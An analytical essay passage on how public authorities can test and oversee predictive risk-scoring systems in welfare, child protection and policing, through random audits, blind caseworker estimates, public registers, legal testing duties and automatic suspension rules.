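Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason for cancellation, which suggests that authorities sometimes notice when a system doesn't work. But the category also includes political concerns about whether a system did its job, so we can't conclude that someone measured precision or recall in all 31 cases. Among the systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge.

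The study may exaggerate the role of the press, because the researchers found many of their cases through media reports and campaigners. A department that quietly switched off a bad model would be much less likely to appear in the study. The researchers did most of their work in 2020, so the counts don't describe the systems that authorities use now.

In a case resembling the Amsterdam trial, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, while it was still testing it. Their findings contributed to the state's decision not to go ahead. Visibility alone was not enough to stop Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients and continued for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

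### Random audits of unflagged cases

An authority can estimate recall by investigating a random sample of unflagged cases. The housing benefit figures suggest this need not be expensive. Needless reviews of 200,000 people cost £4.4 million, or about £22 each. At that price, reviewing 2,000 unflagged claims would cost about £44,000.

Testing would also burden claimants. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, about 1,979 of the 2,000 people sampled would have to find their payslips even though they had claimed the right amount. The agency could reduce this burden by checking records it already has before contacting anyone. The DWP already reviews random samples of claims for some benefits to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. If it recorded whether its software had flagged each sampled claim, it could estimate recall without involving any more claimants.

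Random visits to families would be much harder to justify, but child-welfare agencies could randomly select some of the cases they already review. New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) explains how the city's child-welfare agency uses its severe-harm model. A quality assurance team has time to review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, so it chooses the ones with the highest predicted risk and looks for gaps in the field office's investigation.

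The model predicts harm to children, though, and the reviewers are looking for gaps in staff work. Nobody can tell from the high-scoring cases alone whether those gaps are more common in them than in other cases. The team could find out by choosing 300 of its 3,000 cases at random. About 300 high-risk investigations would then lose their extra review, which an agency might find hard to defend if a child in one of them came to harm.

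### Judging before seeing the score

The council could hide the 74 until the caseworker has looked for evidence in the file and recorded her own estimate. In Buçinca and her colleagues' experiment with meal ingredients, such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, though people disliked the ones that helped most. Green also considers these designs promising but doubts that any can make human oversight fully reliable.

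Green offers a good reason to try this order. Authorities usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. A caseworker who writes down her estimate first can at least do the easier task without being influenced by the algorithm.

The estimates would also help the council test the software. Two years later, it could compare the caseworkers' estimates and the software's scores with the care records. If the two were equally accurate, the scores would add little. An ordinary log of overrides can't show whether the scores add anything, because staff have seen the score before they decide.

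The drawback is the extra time. If an estimate takes three minutes, a caseworker with forty files a day would spend two hours on estimates. She might start entering 50 for everyone just to reveal the score. The council could instead ask for estimates in a random one in ten files, which would take twelve minutes a day and still provide a record for testing.

Caseworkers may also worry that managers will use the record against them. Bowker and Star found a similar problem among the Iowa nurses, who wanted the hospital to see their work but knew that a detailed list of tasks would make them easier to monitor. The council could reduce this fear by keeping the estimates out of staff appraisals, though it would have to persuade caseworkers that it would do so.

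### Public registers

A register lists the systems an authority uses, so that journalists, researchers and the public know what to ask about. It works only if authorities recognise their own systems and describe them usefully.

In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 government agencies that the law allows to automate decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out if they did. Only 4 disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Another 9 mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and 10 did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on it.

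An agency with the power to automate decisions may not use it. The office found outside evidence of automation at only one of the ten silent agencies, and it did not ask any of them directly. Most automation in Australian government follows fixed rules and makes no predictions. The review is therefore evidence of poor disclosure, but it does not show that ten agencies were hiding predictive systems or that any system was inaccurate.

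New York City's register is more detailed. In 2025, 58 agencies took part and 19 of them reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, since a record number of agencies participated. Agencies have to describe up to 18 features of each tool, including its purpose, its data, its supplier and how often staff use it, but they do not have to report how often it is right.

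The entry for the severe-harm model omits the results of the test. In it, the child-welfare agency states that it trained the model on 815,284 observations and tested it on 205,241, and that the outcome is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The agency also states that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. These details answer some of the criticisms that Defector made of earlier entries.

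For two other models, the agency says it made sure that no family appeared in both the training and the test data. It gives no such assurance for the severe-harm model. If the same families were in both, the model could have done well partly by recognising them, and its test results would overstate its accuracy. The agency may have taken the same precaution for this model without saying so, and a reader who knows about testing can now ask whether it did.

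The register also excludes programs that apply fixed eligibility rules, because they do not count as algorithmic tools, even though a mistake in one could stop thousands of people from getting a benefit. Yet the 86 tools it lists include automatic captions for Zoom meetings. The length of the list may therefore be a poor measure of how many important systems the public can now see.

The British government launched a transparency standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Unlike New York's form, it has a place to describe how well a model performs. But it is a policy, not a law, and it doesn't oblige councils or police forces, including Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police, to publish anything.

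### Duties to test before and during use

A legal duty to test could help where nobody in an authority would otherwise ask for a test. It would give the purchasing officer a reason to include testing in the contract and the service manager a reason to find staff time for it each year.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties of this kind for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Developers will have to test these systems and state how accurate they are, and authorities will have to monitor the ones they use. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

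In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior officials can waive the requirements. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it would not have required the Plainfield police to test anything.

A duty to test can easily fail if it lets the authority choose the measure. Avon and Somerset Police could have satisfied a loosely written rule by reporting the accuracy of their offender model, which was high but almost meaningless. A more useful rule would require precision, an estimate of recall based on unflagged cases, and a comparison with a simple alternative.

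A rule that required a test only before launch would probably have allowed the housing benefit system, because the DWP's pilot had good results and the problem appeared later, in live use. Repeating the test every year takes staff time and may find nothing for years, but an authority that tests only once cannot know whether its result still holds.

### Whether human oversight makes poor systems acceptable

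Many governments have instead required a person to oversee the algorithm. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised officials' discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that these policies fail to catch errors, and that they can also make a poor system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it.

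One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about doubts over its accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a tool that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify that influence, and the judge's discretion doesn't show that the tool is either useful or good enough.

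In another case, Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and disciplined the officers involved, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Facial recognition identifies people and doesn't predict what they will do, but an authority could just as easily blame a caseworker for following a bad risk score.

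Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win approval after a public review. He doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight or give up algorithms altogether.

Green's criticism of oversight has two good replies. The Allegheny County screeners caught some faulty scores, as he acknowledges, so oversight can work where staff have other information and the authority to act on it. And a person may be worth having even if she doesn't improve accuracy, because she can listen to a parent's explanation and respond to circumstances that no database contains. But authorities still need to test the software in both cases, because even if the screeners caught, for example, a third of the errors, the county would need to know how many the software makes.

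His own proposal also has a weakness, because a written justification is only as reliable as the test behind it and goes out of date. Members of the public who read a justification for the housing benefit system would have seen that its pilot had a precision of two in three, and might reasonably have approved the system.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize calls for transparency because they often assume that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it and hold somebody responsible. Someone can read every line of a program without learning how officials use it or whom it affects. Disclosure may also bury the important facts among trivial ones, and it achieves little if the people who find a problem can't make anyone fix it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining a system together with the people and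 institutions around it.

This is a serious problem for registers, because a parent in New York could read the whole entry on the severe-harm model and still not know whether to worry about it. It is a smaller problem for tests, because nobody needs to understand a model to count its mistakes. The Markup compared Geolitica's predictions with crime reports without having to work out how Geolitica produced them. Big Brother Watch learned the precision of the housing benefit system from totals.

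But a count alone doesn't show why precision fell or what the authority should change. The housing benefit figures have several possible explanations, and someone would have to examine the threshold, the claims and the reviewers' work to choose between them. Infrastructural inversion is useful here because it directs attention to those arrangements. Ananny and Crawford are also right about power, since publishing Avon and Somerset's thousands of performance scores would not by itself have obliged anyone to turn off a bad model.

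Bowker and Star found the idea of keeping all knowledge retrievable, so that people could always debate it again, appealing but impossible in a working organisation. An authority therefore has to choose which facts to keep in view, and there is a strong case for including a predictive system's error rates.

### When the remedy becomes routine

People could also stop noticing each of these remedies. A yearly test may produce a report that nobody reads, and a caseworker may enter her estimate as automatically as she once accepted the score. In a small example from New York's register, the instructions printed in the 2026 report include the line "See XXXX for full definitions" three times. Evidently nobody corrected this harmless slip before publication, although the definitions are only a few pages further on.

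A routine check can still protect people, as the inspection of household wiring does even though most people never think about it. But it works only if a bad result leads to action, even when nobody was paying attention beforehand. There is no sign that Bristol's weekly accuracy measure led to action when the scores got worse.

An authority could make the consequence automatic. Suppose the benefits agency audits 2,000 unflagged claims each year and expects to find about 21 errors. It could decide in advance that if an audit finds more than 30, the software will stop flagging claims until a named director has explained the result and signed off on restarting it. If the software had not changed, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one audit in forty. If it began to miss twice as many errors, the rule would stop it more than nine times in ten.

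The rule would turn a bad test result into a breakdown. Staff would notice the missing flags as quickly as they notice a server failure, and somebody would have to find out what was wrong before work could resume. The agency would sometimes lose a useful system for a few weeks because of an unlucky sample, which might be unacceptable for a service that protects children. Such an agency could instead keep the system running and require the director to respond to the result within a fixed number of days.

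Auditors would also face pressure to avoid a shutdown. Bowker and Star observe that building inspectors and builders often know each other, and that inspectors routinely overlook small deviations from the code. An auditor who has found 30 errors and comes to a doubtful thirty-first may be tempted to overlook it, particularly if she works for the director who would have to sign.
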